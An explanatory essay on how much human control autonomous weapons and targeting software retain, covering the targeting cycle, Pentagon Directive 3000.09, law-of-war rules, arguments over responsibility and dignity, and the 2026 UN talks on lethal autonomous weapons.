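# Human control and logistical dependence in autonomous military targeting

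## How a strike is decided and which parts a machine can take over

Military targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack, attacks it and checks the result. People have handed parts of that work to machines for a long time. Some torpedoes of the Second World War homed on the noise of a ship's propellers. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group on AI policy, lists four kinds of weapon, in service for decades, that can select and engage targets under defined conditions: the Phalanx gun that protects warships at close range, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles, and drones of the Harpy class, which dive into enemy radars. (To engage a target, in military language, is to attack it.)

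Newer software has widened the practice. Cheap drones now carry image-recognition programs, and headquarters use decision-support systems, which gather data and propose or rank targets for a person to approve. Every US combatant command uses one of these, Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much of the decision to use force such a weapon should be allowed to take over. How much human labour these weapons still need is a separate question. People build, launch and repair them, and update their software.

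### The steps of a strike

Soldiers divide a strike into a targeting cycle of six steps: find, fix, track, decide, engage and assess. In American doctrine, the fourth step is called "target". Suppose a unit with small explosive drones is watching a road behind enemy lines, and a supply truck comes along.

Someone first has to find a target, such as a truck, usually by watching video from a reconnaissance drone. Software can watch the same video all night and draw a box around anything that resembles a vehicle. It can also use other evidence. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how Ukraine's battlefield management program, Delta, combines drone video with satellite data, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot.

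Fixing the truck means establishing where it is and what it is. Software can work out the coordinates from the drone's position and camera angle, then attach a label and a score for the model's confidence. The label describes little beyond appearance, so a score of 0.9 for "truck" doesn't show whether the truck is carrying shells or flour. To determine that, an analyst usually needs information from outside the picture, such as an intercepted call or the depot the truck left from.

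The camera has to track the truck as it moves. Software can do this on an open road, but if the truck drives under trees and three similar trucks come out the other side, a person may have to work out which one the camera was following.

A commander then decides whether to strike, judging whether the truck is a lawful target, who else is near it and whether it is worth a drone. In a large headquarters, more people share this step: analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the proposal and a commander makes the final choice, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. Software can rank the truck against other targets and suggest a weapon, but the American military wants it to do more. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such product. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute,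 a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners now ask software to work out the right means of attack and then build the chain of steps leading to the strike.

Handing the decision itself to a machine would take little extra engineering. A program that already ranks targets and sends the top one to an operator's screen could send it to the drone instead. A person remains at this step mostly because of policy, law and distrust of the program's output.

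A pilot engages the truck by flying the drone into it over a video link. Some drones have terminal guidance, which is onboard software that steers the last approach without a link to the operator. The pilot marks the truck on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on course if the video cuts out. A second drone then films the truck, and someone assesses whether it is out of action and whether the blast hurt anybody else. Software can help by comparing images from before and after the strike.

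According to CSIS, each side in Ukraine uses a crew of three to six people for one such strike. The crew includes a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive payload, and a commander, who alone decides whether the attack goes ahead.

American doctrine is moving towards letting machines initiate more of this cycle. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The existing rules assume that a person starts each action, while the new text foresees AI starting some steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The Pentagon has not published the document, so outsiders cannot check which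 steps it covers.

### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war limits the decision to strike, whether a person or a machine makes it. In 1977, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions set out the three rules that matter most for targeting.

Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim attacks only at the former.

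Under the rule of proportionality, attackers may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the attack would break either of the other two rules.

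For the truck, distinction depends on whose it is and what it is doing, and proportionality depends on who is standing beside it. Precautions might mean waiting ten minutes for it to leave the village. None of the three rules mentions software, and lawyers disagree about what the rules imply for its use. Legal experts told CNN that AI speeds up lethal decisions, which raises new questions about when and how often a person needs to be involved.

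### Degrees of autonomy

The most widely used definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012 and is quoted here in its current form (2023). The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the sophistication of the technology doesn't affect the classification.

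A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may detect, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. "Fire and forget" missiles also qualify if crews use them so that the seeker is likely to detect only the chosen target when it switches on.

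If a weapon can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, the Pentagon classes it as an autonomous weapon system. This category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Many writers speak of a loop instead. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack; with a human on the loop, a person can watch and stop it; with a human out of the loop, a person can do neither once the system is active. The Congressional Research Service matches these to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The match is good enough for most purposes, but the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, whereas people who speak of loops often reserve that word for weapons that nobody supervises. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026),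 for instance, quotes a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force while an operator can override them, which plainly makes them autonomous in the Pentagon's sense.

Here is how five kinds of system compare.

| System | Who selects the target | Who approves the attack | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Pilot or commander | Commander, shortly before the strike | In the loop |
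| Drone with terminal guidance | Operator, who marks it on a screen | Operator or commander, before the software takes over | In the loop (semi-autonomous) |
| Loitering munition | Operator (Switchblade 600) or the munition (Harpy) | A person, for that target (Switchblade) or for the launch only (Harpy) | In the loop or out of it |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | The gun's radar and computer | Crew, in advance, by switching the mode on | On the loop (operator-supervised) |
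| Decision-support system | Software proposes, a person chooses | Commander | In the loop, though the software is not itself a weapon under the directive |

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that can wait over an area before it attacks. The table splits this category because it covers very different machines. Operators flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive. The Harpy has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, which arguably made it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's test, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The people who launch a Harpy, or switch a ship's gun to automatic, approve a place, a time and a kind of object before they know which particular object the weapon will hit.

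Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive depends largely on how narrowly the operator has to choose the target. The directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a model of tank. So an operator who sends a drone against the tank column at a bridge is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sends the same drone to destroy any tank of a given model in the valley is using an autonomous one.

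The hardware may be identical in both cases, so an inspector may not be able to tell from a drone's capabilities alone which category it belongs to. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with others in a swarm. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop.

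Whether autonomous weapons have arrived depends on the definition. CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning one that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. It considers Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator, the closest so far. The directive sets a much lower threshold, which a thirty-year-old radar-hunting drone arguably meets.

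### Two kinds of dependence on people

A weapon has decision dependence if it needs a person to make or approve its targeting choices, and upkeep dependence if it needs people to build, supply, launch, power, repair and update it. In the drone crew, the weapon depends on the commander for decisions and on the engineer for upkeep. A change can remove the need for one without affecting the need for the other.

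The ship's gun depends on people for upkeep but hardly at all for firing decisions. In automatic mode, it picks out incoming missiles and fires on them without anyone approving each shot. But it empties its magazine in well under a minute of firing, and sailors then have to reload it. It relies on the ship's power and technicians for everything else.

Some simpler weapons show the reverse. A soldier can lay a directional mine at the end of a firing cable and leave it for days. It needs no fuel, crew or software in that time, but it will not go off until the soldier works the switch. People still had to manufacture the mine and carry it there, so it has some upkeep dependence, though far less than any weapon in the table.

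Software also needs upkeep. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the Pentagon fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands to support decision-support systems. It cites as a good example an Army corps that develops these systems by pairing operators with software engineers. Upkeep also depends on suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval.

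People who maintain a weapon have some power over it, but that power acts slowly. Sailors can eventually silence a gun by no longer reloading it, but that will not stop the burst it is already firing. Stopping the burst requires final authority, the power to approve or stop a particular attack. A force can give this authority to a machine and still have as many people doing maintenance as before.

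### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon

The same White House memorandum, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, two publications argued over how the update should treat software such as Maven, which does not launch weapons but influences what they hit.

CSIS wants to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". It bases this on the directive's own test, which concerns the human's role and has no physical component. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike could therefore meet the test as well as any drone. CSIS argues that if officials keep reading the category as a list of flying objects, the software that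 makes the lethal decision will escape the testing and accountability they demand of the munition.

Just Security proposes keeping the categories but defining their terms more precisely. In its main example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The formation was a "specific target group" when the commander approved the attack, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one, and what responsibility the commander bears if they hit something unlawful. Redefining software as a weapon would not settle these questions, because the ambiguity is in the term "specific target group".

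The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Just Security concedes that nobody can say how the directive's current text would classify AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions, and that autonomy may come to reside more in a network of machines than in any single weapon. The CSIS proposal is inconsistent about which software it covers. Its definition includes only software that acts without further human intervention. CSIS expects such software soon but does not claim that Maven works this way today. Yet CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include programs that only make recommendations. Under the definition, software falls outside the category if a commander clicks to approve each proposed target, however little the commander knows about the target.

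The House Armed Services Committee took a third approach in its version of the 2027 defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in June that the bill would have the Pentagon write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including the development of targets and the choice of weapons. In what Clark described as a "big change", the rules would cover software that only proposes targets, whether or not it is called a weapon.

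## The view that a person must decide each attack

A large group of states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots hold that a person must decide each attack. They want a treaty that limits autonomous weapons however a defence ministry classifies them, while American officials and think tanks are arguing about how to classify a weapon.

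Deciding each attack does not always mean approving every shot, because an attack, in the law of war, can be an operation that includes several strikes. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the last week of expert talks in Geneva, the ICRC's delegate said that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. People must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A ship's gun in automatic mode can meet that standard, but a swarm ordered to hunt across a province for a week almost certainly can't.

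### Legal judgment and changing facts

The legal argument is that the law of war binds states and people, not machines, so a person must judge whether an attack respects distinction, proportionality and precautions. The governments in Geneva provisionally agreed on the first point, which appears in the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS).

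Those judgments depend on facts that change. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers use it, but the law protects it again once it returns to carrying civilians. A weapon given the bus's description in the morning may be unable to detect that the army handed the bus back at noon.

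Judging whether a person is a lawful target is harder still. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender gains legal protection within seconds, and may look much as they did when shooting a moment earlier. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

Whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to make the legal judgment without knowing exactly what it will strike or when. That judgment is sound only if the facts behind it are likely to hold until the strike, which usually requires a short mission in a small area against targets that won't become civilian. Norway's delegate added that attackers have a duty of constant care and must reassess as circumstances change. A decision before launch is therefore enough for some attacks but not all.

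The best reply is that weapons have acted on fixed criteria for generations. People who use naval mines and homing torpedoes don't break the law merely because nobody reviewed the last few seconds of the attack. Singapore's delegate told the experts that air defence may leave only seconds to react, which is too short for a person to intervene meaningfully. The delegate also argued that legality depends on the effects a commander expects and doesn't require perfect prediction. Israel's delegate went further and denied that the law requires a human determination for each use.

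This reply refutes the view that a person must decide every shot. It is much weaker against the position of the ICRC, which says the limits it wants already reflect how armies use existing autonomous weapons. A ship's gun is tolerable because it fires for a short time at fast objects over water, and few civilian objects look like an incoming missile.

Mines are also an awkward precedent for the other side. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine can't tell a soldier from a child. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people copies the mine treaty's language about the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. (Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since decided to leave the mine treaty, so the precedent is weaker than it was.)

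### Someone who can answer for a death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case about responsibility in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. Writers usually call the problem the responsibility gap, a phrase Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for learning machines in general. Sparrow's premise is that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considers who might be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills people it shouldn't have.

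The programmers might be to blame, but they may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes choose badly, and a machine that learns will do things they couldn't foresee. Blaming the commander who sent it out seems unfair if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander could neither predict nor control its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong, and compares it to using child soldiers, who can act on their own but can't fairly carry the blame.

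In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the experts at the negotiations that real accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons. Panama's delegate similarly said that without human control, it is hard to establish who is legally responsible for a war crime.

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that commanders can be responsible for what they release, just as an officer who fires inaccurate rockets into a town is responsible for the harm they do. Officers choose the weapon, the place and the moment, and if they don't know how the weapon will behave, releasing it may itself be reckless. Sparrow's argument also applies only to a machine so independent that its choices no longer trace back to the person who launched it, and a drone that sorts vehicles into types is far less independent than that. The law also already allows for some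 deaths without a culprit, since a pilot who bombs the wrong house after careful checks has usually committed no crime.

That answer covers careless releases well, but Pakistan's delegate pointed out that if the law requires only that personnel act with care, a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. Pakistan wants states to guarantee both.

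The difference matters most when a careful officer releases a weapon and its software makes a mistake. A single mistake looks much like the pilot's, but an army can load the same program onto ten thousand drones, and the same mistake may then kill many people before anyone can be called careless. Once officers know about the fault, they are plainly responsible if they release more of the drones. The gap in responsibility is therefore real but narrower than Sparrow supposed, and its size depends on how quickly armies investigate their errors. The December 2025 draft would require states to have mechanisms for such investigations.

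### Killing by profile

Many people would object to an autonomous weapon even if it always told soldiers from civilians and somebody always answered for its use. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, presented this objection to the Human Rights Council in 2013.

The argument from dignity is roughly that killing a person is acceptable, if it ever is, only when whoever does it can grasp that the target is a person and could hold back. A machine that matches sensor data to a profile can't grasp this. It registers a man in a trench as a heat source of a certain shape, so it denies his dignity even when the killing is lawful and hits the intended man. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called such weapons "morally repugnant", as Human Rights Watch notes in its review of the Pentagon's directive, and Stop Killer Robots (2025)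 described its aim as rejecting the automation of killing. Better engineering could in principle weaken the arguments from law and responsibility, but not the argument from dignity.

If dignity requires that someone consider each victim as an individual, most killing in modern war violates it, not only killing by autonomous weapons. An artillery crew twenty kilometres away, for example, fires at a set of coordinates and never learns who was there.

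A commander who sends autonomous drones against a trench has decided much the same thing as one who shells it, so supporters of this view can't easily separate the two cases by saying that a person decided to shell those soldiers at that moment. They might make a better distinction by objecting to the sorting of people by profile, which shells don't do. That objection also applies to some strikes by humans, since American drone crews have attacked people they couldn't name because their behaviour fitted a pattern.

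So the dignity argument either forbids far more than its supporters want or becomes an objection to profiling, whether a person or a machine does it. It is the weakest of the three arguments against autonomous weapons specifically, though it may be the closest to what the public feels. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and autonomy. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were not broadly opposed to the other uses, which suggests that the public and the campaign are worried about the same thing.

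### What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners call their standard "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" to the Pentagon's "judgment" because "control" covers both the mental act of deciding and the physical act of making the weapon comply. For example, a commander may correctly judge that an attack has become unlawful but lack the control to call it off.

The drafts in Geneva turn this into fairly practical limits, which Bonnie Docherty listed in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the experts. Suppose a brigade wants to send autonomous drones against tanks in a valley. Someone in the chain of command would first have to assess whether the attack is lawful. The commander would then set limits such as these:

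- The drones may attack tanks, and not vehicles in general.
- They must stay within a marked stretch of the valley and stop after half an hour, while the commander's information about who is there is still good.
- After four strikes, they need a new authorisation.
- Their software can't add targets or widen the area unless a person changes the mission.
- The crew can switch them off, or the drones disable themselves when the time is up.

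The figures are illustrative, because the drafts contain none. The ICRC's delegate acknowledged that the drafts set no maximum area or duration, but argued that states must apply every measure on the list, even though the details will vary. Israel's delegate called the measures practical tools that states may use where appropriate, and Canada's delegate also denied that they were cumulative obligations. Norway's delegate particularly wanted to keep the limit on the number of strikes, as a practical way to ensure that the weapon does what its commander intended.

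The lack of figures is a weakness in the campaign's position. Human Rights Watch complains that the Pentagon never explains what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. One could make the same complaint about "meaningful". Two armies could both claim meaningful control, one with a half-hour limit and the other with a three-day limit. The list at least requires each to state its limit, which gives lawyers and allies something definite to dispute.

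### Where its supporters differ

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and to ban any autonomous weapon that targets people. They would require states to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. It would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This is a narrower set of targets than the law allows, and it would exclude the borrowed bus even while it was full of soldiers.

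Many governments that favour a treaty were willing to start with less. The draft before the experts in late August 2026 would have banned autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It did not ban targeting people, and it no longer restricted the weapons to objectives that are military by nature. Docherty urged states to adopt the draft anyway and said that a ban on targeting people could wait for the treaty negotiations.

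In practice, the two sides disagree about weapons such as a drone that hunts soldiers along a trench line after every civilian has left. If the drone behaves predictably, the narrower approach permits it. The ICRC would prohibit it regardless, partly because it expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

A ban on weapons aimed at people fits the legal argument better than the dignity argument. A drone that recognises tanks also kills their crews, and its targeting takes even less account of the people it kills than the targeting of a drone that recognises soldiers. The ICRC still has a good legal reason to treat the two kinds of weapon differently, because people become civilian far more often than tanks do.

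### The UN talks

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Governments agreed in 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons there.

The number of states in favour depends on what they are asked to support. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a non-binding General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's monitoring project, counted 130 states that had at some point favoured a binding treaty and 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Seventy of those 76 belonged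 to the CCW, which is a majority of its members but far fewer than its rules require.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years under a Dutch chair. EJIL: Talk! published a legal commentary on the report's definition, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026).

The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair also distinguished on the closing day between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a whole class of targets, which is nearly the same distinction the Pentagon drew. It is less clear how this distinction fits with a definition based on capability when a drone that could hunt any tank goes after one chosen column.

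Delegates spent much of the last week debating the order of a few words. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel's delegate objected that this wording suggested continuous human supervision, and said people may also exercise judgment when they design a system, plan its mission or decide to activate it. Britain's delegate wanted judgment to remain human but said human mechanisms are only one part of control. Pakistan's delegate warned that if "human" describes only the judgment, readers may conclude that a machine can control itself. Norway's delegate was "very skeptical" of changing the order but willing to consider it as part of a package.

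The report uses the phrase "control and human judgment", the word order that Israel and Britain supported. A week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the result good enough to start negotiations. Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating for the record that the text creates no new legal duties and should not become the basis for a treaty.

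The governments that oppose a binding treaty have somewhat different reasons. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that they can reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. The United States objects to the concept of human control itself. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, the American delegation said that "human control" is a new term that the law of war doesn't require and that states understand in different ways. It would rather spell out what existing law demands. The Geneva debate gives some support to the claim that states understand the term differently, since delegates who all accepted the word "control" disagreed over whether it includes a decision made before launch.

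The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch treaty negotiations, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the delegates reached an agreement after four in the morning on the last day.

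States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that treaty supporters had wanted "negotiate" instead of "elaborate". Russia insisted on removing a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The conference's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

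Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW. In 2008, governments tired of deadlock there completed a ban on cluster munitions through the Oslo Process, separate talks in which no single country had a veto. Rauf expects a similar attempt on autonomous weapons only if the next two years bring little progress and enough governments are willing to act. Such a treaty could include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined the cluster munitions ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too.

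## The view that commanders and designers can supply the judgment

The United States and Britain accept that people must supply the judgment behind an attack, but not that someone must judge each target individually. People also exercise judgment when they design a weapon, test it, authorise it and limit where and when it can fire. An engineer who makes a drone ignore any vehicle it can't classify with confidence partly decides what it will attack, as does a colonel who restricts it to one stretch of valley for half an hour.

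### Judgment before launch

One argument for this view is that people can judge better early on than at the last moment. An operator who approves a strike just before it happens may have ten seconds and a blurred picture. The people who build and test the weapon's target list have months, and they can consult lawyers and check how the software handles photographs of local ambulances. If a last-second approval adds little, it makes sense to put the effort into the earlier work that changes what the weapon does.

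In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the American delegation argued that the key issue is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. By that test, a weapon that nobody is watching can be acceptable if it reliably does what its commander intended, and an approval button may not be enough if the operator can't tell what the weapon will hit.

A judgment made in advance rests on the facts known at the time, so this view, like the ICRC's, depends heavily on limits of time and area. The two views differ mostly on whether a treaty should make these limits compulsory or each armed force should choose its own.

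Britain's formula is "context-appropriate human involvement", which the Ministry of Defence set out in its June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set in advance. That is close to the American position, though "involvement" is a weaker word than "judgment", since a person can be involved in an attack without deciding anything. Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, a promise the United States has not made. The promise is hard to check. A House of Lords committee complained in December 2023 that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

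### Command instead of control

Researchers in Australia would go further and drop control as the standard. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from the military distinction between command and control, which civilians mostly don't make. In Australian doctrine, commanders have responsibility, authority and accountability, and their job is to decide and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how part of a force carries out its orders.

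Proponents of this view argue that meaningful human control assumes machines have little autonomy and people micromanage them. As robots take on more complex tasks and each soldier takes charge of more robots, the human role moves from control towards command. An armed force that insists on control would then limit what its machines can do.

This view is modelled on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted. A commander states the purpose and the desired result, sets the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out the method. Hepworth and colleagues list four functions: establishing the intent, assigning roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. A commander might order a drone swarm to stop supplies reaching a bridge before dark and to stay out of the village, accept the loss of half the drones, and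 watch the results, without choosing which trucks to attack.

But mission command works because subordinates understand the purpose of an order. A lieutenant who is told to stop supplies, and finds that the trucks are full of refugees, should hold fire, because shooting would be a crime and would not help the mission. A program that recognises trucks has only a description of the target, which somebody derived from that purpose. The paper partly concedes this. Its table of mission-command principles lists whether machines can meet each one, and several of the answers are "Yes and No", depending on the context.

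For today's munitions, command therefore consists largely of setting targets, boundaries and time limits, which the ICRC would call control. The complaint about micromanagement is fair against anyone who wants a person to operate every weapon directly, but the ICRC's delegate explicitly did not ask for that. The idea of command is still useful for assigning responsibility. A lieutenant who fires on refugees shares the blame with the officer who gave the order, but a drone can't. A commander should therefore answer for more of what a machine does than of what a soldier does, which is a stricter standard than the comparison with mission command suggests.

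### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets U.S. policy on autonomous weapons. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that target people.

The directive never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The rest of the directive mainly sets out duties that are supposed to make the judgment possible.

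The armed services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly, and must retest it after changes. Operators need training, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and a display that distinguishes their actions from the machine's.

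The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area.

It also does not require perfection. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is a reasonable standard for any weapon, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

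Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
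| Drone with terminal guidance that only attacks a target the operator marked | Not required |
| Supervised automatic gun that defends a crewed ship or a base against missiles | Not required |
| Supervised automatic gun that defends an uncrewed vessel against drones | Not required |
| Autonomous system that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Not required |
| Supervised automatic gun that defends a base against soldiers | Required |
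| Munition that searches an area and picks its own vehicles | Required |
| Mines, cyber tools and unarmed drones | Outside the directive |

The exemptions for defensive guns cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. American officials therefore distinguish weapons that target objects from weapons that target people, as the ICRC does, but they use the distinction to decide which weapons get extra scrutiny, while the ICRC wants to use it to decide which weapons to ban.

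The 2023 revision kept the central phrase from 2012 but changed some of the rules around it. It added the exemption for guns that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also dropped a sentence that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing their link to the operator. Dropping that sentence has limited effect, because a drone designed to choose new targets by itself counts as autonomous and still needs senior review.

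### A loitering munition under review

Suppose a company offers the US Army a loitering munition. An operator marks an area of six kilometres by four. The munition flies there, spends up to an hour searching for enemy armoured vehicles of the types in its library, and dives on one without anyone approving that particular vehicle.

The officials would first classify the weapon as autonomous, because the operator has chosen a class of vehicle and not a particular vehicle or formation. The company can't avoid the review by adding a mode in which the operator picks the target, since weapons with both modes also need approval. The exemptions for defensive weapons don't apply to a munition that searches for targets.

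Before development, the three officials would have to verify that the design gives the commander real choices, perhaps through a planning screen that shows the search area and the target list. They would check that the munition stays within its 24-square-kilometre area and one-hour limit, and establish what it does when the hour is up. They would also consider the risk to other things in the area, such as a tractor, an ambulance or a captured tank that friendly troops are now driving. The company and the army would need a plan for realistic tests, including against likely countermeasures such as decoys, and lawyers would have to complete a preliminary review.

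Before the munition is fielded, the officials would need to see results in the areas where they had earlier accepted plans. The tests must show how well the munition works against an enemy trying to fool it, and that engineers can correct unexpected behaviour fast enough. Operators must be trained and have procedures to follow. Lawyers must have finished the full legal review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or in the software's inputs that could make it fail.

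Approval covers only the use that the officials reviewed. The army needs both approvals again before it can add supply trucks to the library or move the munition from open desert to a city, provided the change is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on waivers among the notable parts of the 2026 defence act.

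This munition could well pass. In principle, a version that searches a whole province for a week could pass too, if the commander intends this and tests show that the weapon does it reliably. The officials might refuse because of the danger to civilians, and the lawyers might object that no commander can foresee a week of attacks. But they would be relying on their own assessment or on the law of war, because the directive sets no limit that the longer search would exceed.

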